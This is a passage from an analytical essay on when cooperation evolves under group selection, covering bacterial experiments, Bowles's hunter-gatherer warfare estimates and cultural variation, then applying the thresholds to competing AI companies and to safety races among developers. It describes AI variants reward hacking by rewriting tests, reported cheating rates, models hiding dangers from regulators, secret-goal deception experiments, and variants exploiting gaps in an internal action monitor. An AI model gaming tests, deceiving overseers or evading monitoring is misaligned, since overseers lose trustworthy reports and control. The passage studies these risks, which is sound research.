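| 200 | 0.005 | 199 |

The full-grown size of the groups does not appear in this calculation. A well with two or three founders may hold millions of cells a day later, but they are all copies of those founders. The formula 1 + n/(m − 2) does not apply here, because it is for lasting groups and these wells are pooled after every round. With 288 groups, it would wrongly give a threshold of about 3,500 if n were a million, or 1.01 if n were the 2.4 founders. In lasting groups, the number of founders still affects how much new groups differ, but the maximum size, n, also matters, because a lone cooperator's descendants have to take over a full-grown group.

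Chuang also repeated the dilution for five rounds, starting with 10 percent producers and using two to three founders per well. By the end, producers made up more than 95 percent of the population. Chance mattered more in the early rounds, when the three 96-well plates differed most. With 10 percent producers and an average of 2.5 founders, only about seven of the 288 wells should have been founded by producers alone. A single plate would have had about two such wells on average, and one plate in ten would have had none. With only five wells, the chance of getting at least one such well would have been 11 percent.

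The 2009 experiment didn't measure the benefit b and the cost c separately. *Cooperation and Hamilton's rule in a simple synthetic microbial system* (Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler, 2010) reports measuring and controlling the variables in Hamilton's rule, which include both. So costs and benefits can be measured, at least in engineered bacteria. But the rule doesn't include how often groups reproduce, and in the pooling experiments the researchers set that rate themselves.

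### Deaths in war among hunter-gatherers

Darwin's tribes competed partly by fighting. *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?* (Bowles 2009) estimates how much altruism could have reduced an individual's fitness and still have spread because altruistic groups won more wars. Bowles reviewed 34 archaeological and ethnographic sources, discarded unreliable or unrepresentative data, and kept estimates from 15 archaeological and eight ethnographic entries. On average, war caused 14 percent of deaths. The estimates range from zero at a site in Niger to 46 percent at one in Nubia, although a site near the Nubian one had 3 percent.

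To turn deaths into selection between groups, Bowles treats war as a series of fights to the finish. The losing group disappears, and the winners take its land and split in two. If war causes a share D of deaths, a group must be in such a fight with probability 2D per generation, because half of the groups in these fights lose. Let a be the rate at which a group's chance of winning rises with its share of altruists. The group's expected number of successors then rises at a rate of 4Da. This is the g in Kimura's model, where cooperation spreads if gF > s(1 − F), so the largest cost that war could offset is

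s = 4Da × F/(1 − F),

where F is the fraction of genetic variation that lies between groups.

The best data come from Arnhem Land in northern Australia, where researchers have recorded both war deaths and genetic differences. F is 0.04 among seven Aboriginal groups there. Bowles assumes that a is 2, which means a group with 55 percent altruists beats one with 50 percent six times out of ten.

| | Murngin | Tiwi | Anbara |
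|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths caused by war | 21% | 10% | 4.5% |
| Largest cost in groups of 26 | 0.133 | 0.064 | 0.029 |
| Largest cost in very large groups | 0.069 | 0.033 | 0.015 |
| The same if a is 0.5 instead of 2 | 0.017 | 0.008 | 0.004 |

A cost of 0.03 means that altruists have about 3 percent fewer offspring. Without competition between groups, this would reduce them from 90 to 10 percent of a group in about 150 generations.

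The costs for groups of 26 are higher because an altruist also benefits when its own group becomes more likely to win, and this return covers nearly half of the cost. The threshold formulas use the cost that remains after subtracting the cooperator's own share of the benefit, so they should be compared with the figures for very large groups. With F at 0.04, b/c has to exceed 1/F, or 25. The median of the 18 estimates of F that Bowles found for hunter-gatherers, which include Arnhem Land, is 0.075, which would lower the threshold to about 13.

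### How far to trust the war estimates

Bowles says there is no way to estimate a, the benefit of altruism to the group, from data on hunter-gatherers. Its value is therefore still an assumption, and the result is proportional to it, as the last row of the table shows.

For bravery in battle, a matters even more than the number of war deaths. Bowles considers a warrior who has a 20 percent chance of dying in a war that his group wins, while less altruistic members are safe. (If the group loses, everyone dies.) A group wins such a war with probability D per generation, so the warrior's cost is 0.2D. The largest cost that war could offset is also proportional to D, so D cancels out. In very large groups, this kind of bravery spreads if a is above 1.2 when F is 0.04, or above 0.62 when F is 0.075, whether war kills 2 percent of people or 20 percent. More frequent war would only make it spread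 or disappear faster. The death rate does affect the outcome for altruism that is also costly in peacetime, such as sharing food.

The death rates also have problems, many of which Bowles points out. Mobile hunter-gatherers often don't bury their dead, so burials may not be typical, and archaeologists may be keener to publish violent deaths than peaceful ones. It can also be impossible to tell whether the killer came from another group. Other problems make the estimates too low. In one museum collection from California, more than 90 percent of the bones of 2,185 people are missing. Many fatal wounds also leave no mark on bone. When US Army surgeons treated arrow wounds during the Indian Wars, fewer than a third of the arrows had struck bone.

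The time periods are also a weak point. At least six of the 15 archaeological entries date entirely from the last 5,500 years, although Bowles is asking about people who lived more than 10,000 years ago. The observations of the three Arnhem Land groups cover 10 to 20 years each, less than a generation. Glowacki writes in *Myths About the Evolution of War* that the role of war in human evolution is among the most contentious topics in the evolutionary sciences, and that both those who think war is ancient and those who think it developed recently often argue from recent hunter-gatherers and other animals.

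Even with accurate death rates, we wouldn't know how often groups replaced one another. Bowles notes that most of the violence was probably ambushes and revenge killings with occasional casualties. If raids kill 14 percent of the people in every group, no group has to disappear, and the survivors go on having children. Bowles's conversion treats these deaths as if they had all happened in destroyed groups. This probably overstates between-group selection, unless the losers also gave up land or had fewer children afterwards, which Bowles thinks likely.

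If we accept the conversion, group reproduction seems too frequent for the basic formula. At 14 percent per generation, a group lasts about seven generations on average. With 26 people per generation, that is about 190 births for each group replacement, while a neutral type that takes over a group of 26 needs about 650 births to do so. Groups would therefore usually still be mixed when they reproduced, which is consistent with the low values of F.

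Bowles concludes that war may have been frequent enough, for many groups and over long periods, to support quite costly altruism, but not that it did so. The data don't seem to support a stronger conclusion. They make it hard to dismiss between-group selection by arguing that groups rarely fought, but they don't show that altruists won the fights.

### Cultural differences between neighbours

Genetic differences between neighbouring peoples are small because people marry across the border. Customs can differ much more, since newcomers and their children often adopt the local ones. *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality* (Bell, Richerson and McElreath, 2009) compared the two by estimating F, the fraction of variation that lies between groups, for neighbouring groups. The cultural estimates came from answers to the World Values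 Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes, and the genetic estimates came from published data. F was about ten times as large for culture as for genes.

If 1 percent of variation is between groups, b/c has to exceed 100 for cooperation to evolve, but if 10 percent is, b/c only has to exceed 10. A custom could therefore spread through competition between groups even if a gene with the same effects could not.

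Surveys measure what people say they value, and answering requires no sacrifice. Two countries may differ greatly in their stated views on helping strangers but very little in how much help people give. Opinions may also change gradually across a region. The two sides of any border drawn through it will then differ, even if the border has nothing to do with how people form groups or compete.

The reasons cultural differences last also matter. If people punish those who break the local custom, F stays high, but the cost of cooperating relative to defecting falls, so the high F should not be combined with a cost measured where nobody punishes. If customs instead spread because individuals copy successful outsiders, the much stricter condition of Murase and colleagues may apply, in which each adopter starts as the only one in their group.

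### How long group selection would take

In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) examined how often groups in New Guinea died out. This rate limits how fast a custom can spread when groups replace one another, even if the custom does not disadvantage the people who follow it and everyone within a group behaves alike.

Suppose that only groups without the custom die out, with probability e per generation, and that a copy of a random group replaces each one. The share x of groups with the custom then grows by about e·x(1 − x) per generation, and takes about 4.4/e generations to rise from 10 to 90 percent. If e is 14 percent, which is Bowles's average if all war deaths occur in destroyed groups, the rise takes 31 generations, or nearly 800 years at 25 years per generation. If e is 2 percent, it takes about 5,500 years.

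Real groups are mixed, and groups with the custom sometimes die out too, so the custom would normally take longer to spread. With Bowles's average death rate, a = 2 and F = 0.075, a trait with no cost would need about 52 generations, or 1,300 years, to go from 10 to 90 percent. A trait with a cost of 0.03 would need nearly 2,000 years. With the Anbara's death rate and F = 0.04, even a trait with no cost would need more than 7,000 years.

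If a practice spread across a region within a century, the replacement of whole groups is unlikely to be the main reason. More likely, people copied it, moved to the groups that had it, or had it imposed on them. Replacement could still explain slow changes over thousands of years, provided the same groups kept competing in much the same way throughout.

### The quantities still missing

None of these studies measures all the quantities that the threshold for lasting groups needs. The two with the most complete data compare as follows:

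| Quantity | Bacteria in wells | Arnhem Land |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups, m | 288, chosen by the researchers | Unknown; seven groups in the genetic sample |
| Group size | Founders estimated from empty wells; full size not needed | Assumed to be 26 per generation |
| Cost, c | Not measured separately in 2009 | Unknown; the model gives only an upper limit |
| Benefit to the group | Measured as growth | Assumed |
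| Rate of group births | Chosen by the researchers | Inferred from war deaths |
| Differences between groups | Created by dilution | Measured from genes |

The main gap is that none of these studies measured b, c and the rate of group births in the same population. The bacterial experiments come closest to measuring costs and benefits, but their groups don't split or replace one another. The human studies deal with groups that do, but they don't directly measure what an altruist loses or how much the group gains.

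Using the formula with whatever numbers are available can be badly misleading. Seven groups of 26 in Arnhem Land would give a threshold of 1 + 26/5, or 6.2, while the genetic data give 25. The results differ partly because the formula assumes no migration and partly because the numbers describe different kinds of groups. The seven groups in the genetic sample include whole peoples such as the Tiwi, while 26 is the number of people of one generation in a coalition of three small bands. Researchers therefore need to decide which groups actually replace one another, and measure every quantity for those groups, before calculating anything.

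## Applying the conditions to AI developers as competing groups

Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, and they compete for the same customers, staff and computing power. We can apply the threshold to them by treating each company as a group and each of its model variants as an individual. A variant is a version of an AI model with its own training, and an agent is a running copy of a variant that carries out tasks with little supervision. Developers test variants, drop some and train new ones from the rest. The new variants count as "offspring" of the ones they were trained from.

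A cooperator is then a variant that does what the company needs even if this lowers its test score, while a defector raises its score without doing the work. Suppose developers ask both to repair a faulty program. The cooperator looks for the fault, and the defector rewrites the test so the faulty program passes. If the developers look only at test results, they will probably keep the defector. The cost c is the score a cooperator gives up. The benefit b is what the company's other variants gain, for example because satisfied customers pay for more computing power.

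Developers call the defector's behaviour reward hacking, and some current models do it often. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan found a rate of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. So variants differ in this trait, but these rates don't show how much score a model loses by not cheating, or how much its company gains. Without measurements of b and c, any threshold for AI companies only illustrates how the formulas behave and is not an estimate.

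### How many companies to count

In late October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were clearly ahead of other companies on the index that Artificial Analysis (2026) compiles from nine benchmarks. They had the top five models, with Anthropic's best scoring 58 and OpenAI's 57. Google's best model followed at 50. If only the two leaders count as groups, m is 2, so the formula 1 + n/(m − 2) gives no threshold because its denominator is zero.

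Within a month, a third company had caught up. Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon led the same index until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed it with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Gemini 4 Carbon also led the overall ranking on Arena, a website where users vote on anonymous models' answers. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark of 206 professional tasks. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI therefore each led at least one broad comparison in November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) calls them the "three big US labs."

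Less demanding definitions give higher counts. From 16 to 22 November 2026, five companies had a model in the top ten of Arena's overall ranking or its ranking for building web pages, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese news site IT之家. They were the same three plus Meta and Alibaba. In a June 2026 table by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, at least seven companies had a model within ten points of the leader on its capability index. These were the same five plus two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Moonshot. The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in its Summer 2026 safety index, according to *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026).

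If each company has 100 variants, purely for illustration, the thresholds are:

| Which companies count | Number, m | Illustrative threshold for n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Led a broad comparison in November 2026 | 3 | 101 |
| In the top ten of one of the two Arena rankings | 5 | 34 |
| Within ten points of the leader on Epoch AI's index | 7 | 21 |
| Graded in the safety index | 9 | 15 |

Miscounting the companies matters most when there are few of them. Adding a fourth company would reduce the illustrative threshold from 101 to 51, while adding a tenth would reduce it only from 15 to 13.5.

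The number of competing groups depends on which companies compete for the same places. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max costs $4.50 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), while Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra each cost $40. Alibaba may therefore be a serious competitor for routine work even if few customers would trust its model with the hardest tasks. Some models, such as Meta's cheap Muse Ember, don't compete with the leaders at all. Muse Ember is meant for repetitive steps while a larger model does the planning.

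The thresholds also depend on who receives the benefit. If a variant's good work helps its whole company, the variant gets a share of the benefit itself, so the version of the formula for shared benefits applies. The illustrative thresholds for 100 variants are then 50.5 with three companies, 25.75 with five and 17.5 with seven.

### Why 30,000 agents are not 30,000 players

The choice of 100 for n was arbitrary. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. If every agent were an individual and each company had 30,000, the illustrative threshold would be about 10,000 with five companies and about 30,000 with three, which would make cooperation look hopeless.

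This reading is wrong because copies of one variant are not independent players. A replacement changes the mix of behaviours only if the new individual differs from the old one, so the mix stays the same when one agent finishes and another copy of the same variant starts. A company whose 30,000 agents all run one variant is already uniform, so no variants compete within it. When developers switch their platform to a new variant, thousands of agents change together, which amounts to a single replacement.

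For AI companies, n should therefore be the number of distinct variants that compete to be kept, just as the founders counted in Chuang's wells and not the cells that descended from them. The public rankings give a rough idea of how many a company offers. Six of the top ten models in Arena's overall ranking were Anthropic's, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5.2. The meaning of n changes the illustrative thresholds far more than the number of companies does:

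| What counts as an individual | n | 3 companies | 5 companies | 7 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of a company's leading public models | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2.2 |
| An assumed number of internal variants | 100 | 101 | 34 | 21 |
| A running agent (wrong) | 30,000 | 30,001 | 10,001 | 6,001 |

Even six may be too many. Companies sell models at several prices for different purposes, so a cheap, fast model can stay on the market without displacing an expensive one. Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 have separate names, but according to TecAdmin they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. On the other hand, developers may compare many unreleased versions during training, and these don't appear in public rankings.

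Developers may also choose among variants in a way that makes n much less important. In the Moran process, a cooperator's descendants replace the n − 1 defectors one at a time, and they are at a disadvantage at every step. Suppose instead that developers pick one of n candidates as the parent of all later variants, and that payoffs affect their choice only slightly. A lone cooperator then faces a single choice, in which its chance falls by a fraction w[c + (b − c)/n] below 1/n. If whole companies still replace one another as before, the gain between companies is (w/2)(m − 1)(b − c), and cooperation needs

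b/c > 1 + 2n/(n(m − 1) − 2).

For 100 candidates, this illustrative threshold is about 2 instead of 101 with three companies, and about 1.5 instead of 34 with five. But the threshold assumes weak selection. If developers always keep the highest-scoring candidate, they never choose a variant that gives up any of its own score, however much its company would have gained.

Copies of one variant can also become separate individuals if they acquire different behaviours after training. Suppose agents save notes on how they solved a task, and other agents reuse the notes that led to high scores. A trick for cheating on a test could then spread through a company without any new training. In that case, the individuals would be the competing sets of notes, and there could be well over six of them but still far fewer than there are agents.

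### Companies that survive defeat

AI companies usually survive losing to a competitor, whereas a group that loses in the splitting model disappears. OpenAI, for example, lost the lead on Epoch AI's index to Anthropic in February 2024 and later regained it. Competition between companies mostly changes how much each one sells and how much computing power it can buy. This can still favour some variants over others, but more slowly than if the losers' models vanished.

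New companies sometimes come out of old ones. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders worked at OpenAI before they started the company in 2021, as Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* recounts. This resembles a group splitting, except that the founders took their knowledge with them but not the AI models. They trained new ones, which Vox found very similar to OpenAI's. They say they wanted to build a company that put safety first, and when people leave over a disagreement, the two companies differ more than they would if people had left at random. That should make between-group selection stronger, provided the founders' views also affect how they train their models.

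Such foundings are rare compared with new models. Suppose a company replaces one of its variants every two months and gives rise to a new company once every ten years. It then has 60 births for each group reproduction. In a company with n variants, a neutral takeover needs about n(n − 1) births, which is 30 for six variants and 9,900 for 100. The formula for rare splitting would therefore be a tolerable approximation with six variants, but not with 100.

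Companies also copy one another. Anthropic has a voluntary policy of not releasing new versions of its models until they meet certain safety requirements. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME (2025) that competitors would have more reason to copy Anthropic if they saw it doing well. If a competitor adopted such a policy for all its models at once, this would be much like one group replacing another, and the usual formulas would be roughly right.

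A method spreads less easily when a competitor tries it in only one of its variants, because that variant must still outcompete the company's other variants. Suppose there are five companies with six variants each, and payoffs affect competition between companies three times as strongly as competition inside them. Under Murase and colleagues' condition, the illustrative threshold is 1.5 if whole companies adopt a practice, but 5.3 if one variant adopts it at a time.

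Copying is also selective, because companies can see only some of their competitors' practices. Prices are public. Anthropic cut the price of its top model from $10 to $8 per million input tokens on 9 November, and eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price, also down from $10, though this may be a coincidence. Training methods are easier to hide. When an outside group reviewed how fast Anthropic was developing its models, the company removed many details from the published report. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said these details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. A company that invents a method for making variants more cooperative may have the same reason to keep it secret if the method also gives the company an advantage.

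### Companies of very different sizes

The formulas give each group the same maximum size, but AI companies differ greatly in size. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counts 136.1 million changes to public code that it could attribute to AI agents. Anthropic's Claude Code produced 77 percent of them, the three largest agents together produced 91 percent, and the 16 smallest shared 1 percent.

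A common measure of such inequality is the number of equal-sized groups that would be just as concentrated, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. For these shares, that number is between 1.6 and 1.7. As an illustration, the basic formula would give no threshold for a number below two.

These figures can't be taken literally. Amplifying warns that the units differ between agents. It counts whole proposed changes for one agent and a save after every instruction for another. Public code is also only part of one market, and two of the three largest agents, Cursor and Replit, belong to companies that do not appear in any of the four counts above. Nor does a company's output show how many variants the company contains. Still, the figures are a reason not to treat nine companies as nine equal competitors. If one company has most of the customers, what happens among its own variants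 largely determines which behaviour is common overall.

### What competition between companies rewards

Between-group selection favours cooperators only if companies with more cooperative variants do better. Epoch AI's count of leading models shows strong selection for a different trait, capability. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took first place on its capability index and held it for a median of about seven weeks, whereas GPT-4 had held it for 352 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* takes this as a sign that competition has become much fiercer.

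But many of these changes happened inside one company. OpenAI's o3-pro lost the lead to GPT-5 after 58 days, and GPT-5 lost it to GPT-5 Pro after 61. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead about six weeks later, so OpenAI had held it for about five months. Some of the score differences are also tiny. GPT-5 Pro scored about half a point more than GPT-5, while the uncertainty in each score spans nine or ten points. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader and notes that several leads would last longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

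Selection within and between developers favours more capable models. OpenAI replaces its own models with more capable ones, and rivals try to overtake it with even more capable ones. Capability therefore involves no dilemma and no threshold to pass. The index measures what models can do, so it can't show whether competition also favours variants that do honest work at a cost to their own score.

Users' votes don't show this either. Claude Fable 5.2 topped the Artificial Analysis index, but in Arena's overall ranking it had the same score as Claude Opus 4.6, which is nine months older. IT之家 notes that the votes reflect personal preference, not ability. Someone comparing two short answers is also unlikely to find out whether a model would cheat on a task that takes hours.

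Companies that use agents for long projects have a better chance of noticing when a model cheats. Two of the models that led a broad comparison in November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, had low rates of reward hacking in Gray Swan's tests. This may be because customers and benchmark designers penalise cheating, but it is equally possible that the richest companies can afford both to make their models more capable and to train the cheating out. Either explanation could also account for Anthropic's first place in the safety index, and two or three companies are too few to distinguish between them.

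If customers hardly notice the trait, cooperation between variants may be unable to evolve. In the basic model with five companies, no b/c is high enough unless payoffs affect the companies' success more than a quarter as strongly as they affect a variant's chance of being kept. With three companies, the minimum is one half. If each variant shares in its own gift, there is no such minimum, but the b/c threshold rises steeply as payoffs matter less between companies. For five companies with six variants each, the threshold would be 2.25 if payoffs mattered equally at both levels and 13.5 if they mattered only a tenth as much between companies. These figures, too, are illustrations.

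Competition can work against cooperation at both levels. Suppose three companies of equal size do 90, 70 and 50 percent of their work without cheating, and the least honest one grows fastest because it charges the least. If their sales grow by factors of 1.5, 2 and 2.5, the overall share of honest work falls from 70 to 66.7 percent, although no company has changed its behaviour. In Price's equation, the covariance between growth and honesty is negative. This calculation suits AI companies better than the threshold does, because it doesn't require companies to close or split. Researchers would only have to measure how often each company's agents cheat in real use and how fast that use grows.

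### Arguments that selection will make AI selfish

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applied natural selection to AI without assuming any particular number of groups. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on that paper, gives a shorter version. Selection occurs wherever things vary, pass on their traits and spread at different rates, and AI systems meet all three conditions. AI tends to replace people where it does a job better, which will probably produce a growing population of competing AI systems that people may find hard to control. Selection within this population often favours selfish traits, and people may be unable to reverse the resulting spread of AI influence.

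"Selfish" here describes traits that expand the influence of AI systems at the expense of humans, whether or not a system intends this. For example, an AI system that helps people build a more intelligent but less understandable successor behaves selfishly, because people then have less control.

A variant can therefore cooperate within its company and still be selfish in Hendrycks's sense. If it hides a product's dangers from regulators, it may help its company and every other variant there while harming everyone else. Strong competition between companies could favour this behaviour, just as war in Bowles's model favours people who help their own group defeat its neighbours. Passing the threshold would therefore not resolve Hendrycks's concern, and in some cases would add to it.

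*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, also lists selection pressures among seven factors that could make interacting AI systems dangerous.

One objection is that people do most of the selecting. AI developers could keep only the variants that serve people well, provided they can recognise them, just as farmers have bred docile cattle although wild cattle benefit from being fierce. But a developer who selects for test scores will also unintentionally select for undetected cheating.

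The objection is also weaker if AI systems take over the work of building their successors. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that "led" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. None of the work was fully autonomous, so people could still reject a bad variant, but they were doing less of the work that would show them why it was bad.

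Selection might also remove some selfish traits by itself. At an Anthropic team meeting that Vox described in 2023, Kaplan suggested that training might destroy simple forms of deception because they are inefficient. He was discussing an experiment in which Evan Hubinger gave a model a secret goal to see whether standard training would remove it. Hubinger replied that if deception disappeared, the researchers might not have tried hard enough to produce it. Gray Swan's results concern reward hacking, a different behaviour, but they suggest that training does not inevitably remove selfish traits or leave them in place. Some companies' training leaves almost no reward hacking, while other models cheat in more than half of the tests.

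Developers can also police agents directly, which reduces what a defector gains. At Anthropic, a monitor screens every action on the company's main internal platform before the agent carries it out. In August 2026, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. A second system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automatic review, and about 50 of these reach a human. Blocking an action protects the company, but it affects selection only if developers also become less likely to keep the variant responsible. Monitoring also gives variants whose cheating it doesn't recognise an advantage over those that cheat openly.

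Policing inside companies matters more because there are so few companies. With five companies and a 10 percent advantage for the cooperative ones, chance would largely decide which companies prevailed. Inside a company, developers can compare many variants and repeat the tests, so even a small advantage in score can decide which they keep. If that advantage comes from cheating, competition between five companies is unlikely to correct it reliably.

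## Applying the conditions to restraint among AI developers

An AI company that delays a model to test it more thoroughly may lose customers to its competitors. If the delay prevents a disaster that would have hit the whole industry, those competitors benefit as much as the company that waited. The companies are the individuals in this dilemma, whereas they were the groups in the contest between model variants. A cooperator holds back at a cost c, and a defector develops at full speed.

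### The industry as a single group

If we treat each AI company as an individual, the industry is a single group. No other industry would replace it if it did badly, so there is no selection between groups, and selection cannot favour restraint however high b/c is. With so few companies, restraint could still spread by chance. Suppose three companies copy one another as in the Moran process, with b = 5, c = 1 and w = 0.1. If only one company holds back, there is a 23 percent chance that both others end up copying it. That chance would be 33 percent if payoffs had no effect on copying, and it is 44 percent for a lone defector among cooperators.

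Selection depends on how well a company does compared with the others, but the company may care more about how well it does in absolute terms. If all companies share the benefit equally, as in the public goods game described earlier, a company gains by holding back whenever b/c exceeds the number of companies. With a ratio of 6, a company therefore gains from restraint if there are three companies but not if there are nine. Selection disfavors restraint in both cases, because a defector still does better than a cooperator.

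The model still doesn't favor restraint if we treat countries as the groups. The leading developers are American or Chinese, so the number of groups, m, is about 2, and the formula for rare splitting, 1 + n/(m − 2), gives no finite threshold when m is 2. Frequent splitting could produce one, but countries seldom split, and neither the United States nor China is likely to replace the other.

A larger number of countries wouldn't help much either, because the benefit of restraint crosses borders. If American companies slow down and this prevents a worldwide disaster, China gains as much as the United States without giving anything up. Competition between countries then works against restraint, just as competition between companies does. It could favour restraint only if most of the harm from careless development fell on the developer's own country, for example if a company's agents mainly damaged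 that country's networks. This doesn't rule out an agreement between the two governments to hold back, because the formula doesn't include agreements.

### Why more companies make restraint harder

Having more companies helped cooperation when each company was treated as a group. When companies are instead treated as members of a group, adding more of them makes cooperation harder, because each company bears a smaller share of the danger it creates and has more rivals to take business from.

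Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts illustrative numbers on both effects. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a disaster caused by any company ends the future profits of all. A company accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the cumulative hazard of disaster by enough. (A hazard of 0.01 is roughly a 1 percent probability.)

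| | Reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 0.050 | 11% | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 0.083 | 50% | 75% |
| Four companies racing | 0.106 | 95% | 81% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 6% |

With three companies, 0.0025 of the 0.083 comes from impatience for profits, which a common rule would also take into account. Another 0.005 comes from each company ignoring the two thirds of the hazard that fall on its rivals. The remaining 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize, in which a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.

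The 75 percent is a judgement from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not a measurement. Gan set the strength of the contest so that three companies would spend half their computing power on capability. If the risk at full speed were 25 percent, a common rule would reduce it to about 4 percent. Gan also assumes that an extra company doesn't add danger of its own. If it does, the total risk rises with the number of companies in the calculations for up to five, even though each company may race less hard.

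### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already linked the number of competitors to the risk of disaster in a simpler model. N teams race once to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. A larger µ makes the race depend more on capability and less on how much safety each team gives up.

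Suppose no team knows any capability, not even its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth e times the safety level more to it than a rival's win. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/N, and those wins now fail more often, which costs it ε/N. The two effects balance at a safety level of µ/(eN), so the probability of disaster is

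1 − µ/(eN),

or zero if µ is at least eN. With more teams, each has less chance of winning anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting corners.

If every team knows every capability, the most capable team wins, but it can afford only as much safety as its lead allows. With a lead of Δ over the runner-up, its safety level is Δ/e (at most 1). At any higher level, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety far enough to win. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case in which each team knows only its own capability. For µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

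| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Halving the enmity reduces the three figures for three teams to 0, 25 and 32 percent. More teams mean more danger, except when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With µ = 10, the risk falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five.

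Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging mergers is the most useful way to reduce the number of teams. But when companies were treated as groups, a merger made cooperation harder, so whether to encourage mergers depends on which kind of cooperation matters more.

### Races in which developers copy one another

The teams in that model work out their best choice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents an evolutionary model in which developers instead copy whoever does well. Pairs from a large population race over many rounds for a prize. A safe developer gives up some payoff in each round. An unsafe one is s times as fast but may suffer a setback and lose everything, which happens with probability p if it never takes precautions.

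If the race is short, the prize outweighs everything else. Two unsafe developers win and share prizes s times as fast as two safe ones, so developers as a whole do better with precautions only if p is above 1 − 1/s. But copying responds to a different comparison. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival and half of it from an unsafe one, while a safe developer gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Safety is therefore more likely to spread than recklessness only if

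p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If ignoring safety makes developers 50 percent faster, the two limits on risk are 33 and 78 percent in a race between two developers. Between these limits, everybody would do better if all took precautions, but copying leads everybody to drop them. In larger races, the lower limit stays at 33 percent but the upper one rises to 88 percent with three developers and 94 percent with five, so the dilemma covers a wider range of risks.

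When the risk is below 33 percent, Han and colleagues regard reckless development as the better outcome, but this holds only for developers, because the calculation includes no one else's payoffs. If the prize is far away, the gains from each round matter more. In simulations of that case, safe developers and those who play tit-for-tat did better, even at a risk of 60 percent.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) extends the same race by letting developers promise to be safe. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) compares two ways of punishing unsafe developers. Punishing all of them also discourages risk-taking where it would be beneficial. Punishing only those who had promised to be safe avoids this and still greatly reduces unsafe behaviour in the range where there is a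 dilemma.

People playing such a race respond to their rivals more than to the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), participants raced in pairs for at least five rounds. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5, but each unsafe move raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent. Participants made unsafe moves about as often when the maximum risk was 60 percent as when it was 90, contrary to the researchers' prediction. They were more likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent had made one, or when they had fallen behind. These last two patterns come from exploratory analyses, so another experiment needs to confirm them.

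### What small numbers make easier

Two companies can watch and respond to each other more easily than members of a large population can. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* when this ability is enough to keep both companies from racing. In their model, safety research advances at a steady pace, and a risk of disaster arises when the more capable company's AI gets ahead of that research. Each company can speed up or slow down at any time.

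Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a company's own profits by about 20 percent and lowers its rival's by about 10 percent, while safety research advances at half the speed of which the companies are capable. Suppose also that the risk is the same however far ahead of safety research they get. Their conditions then give the following results:

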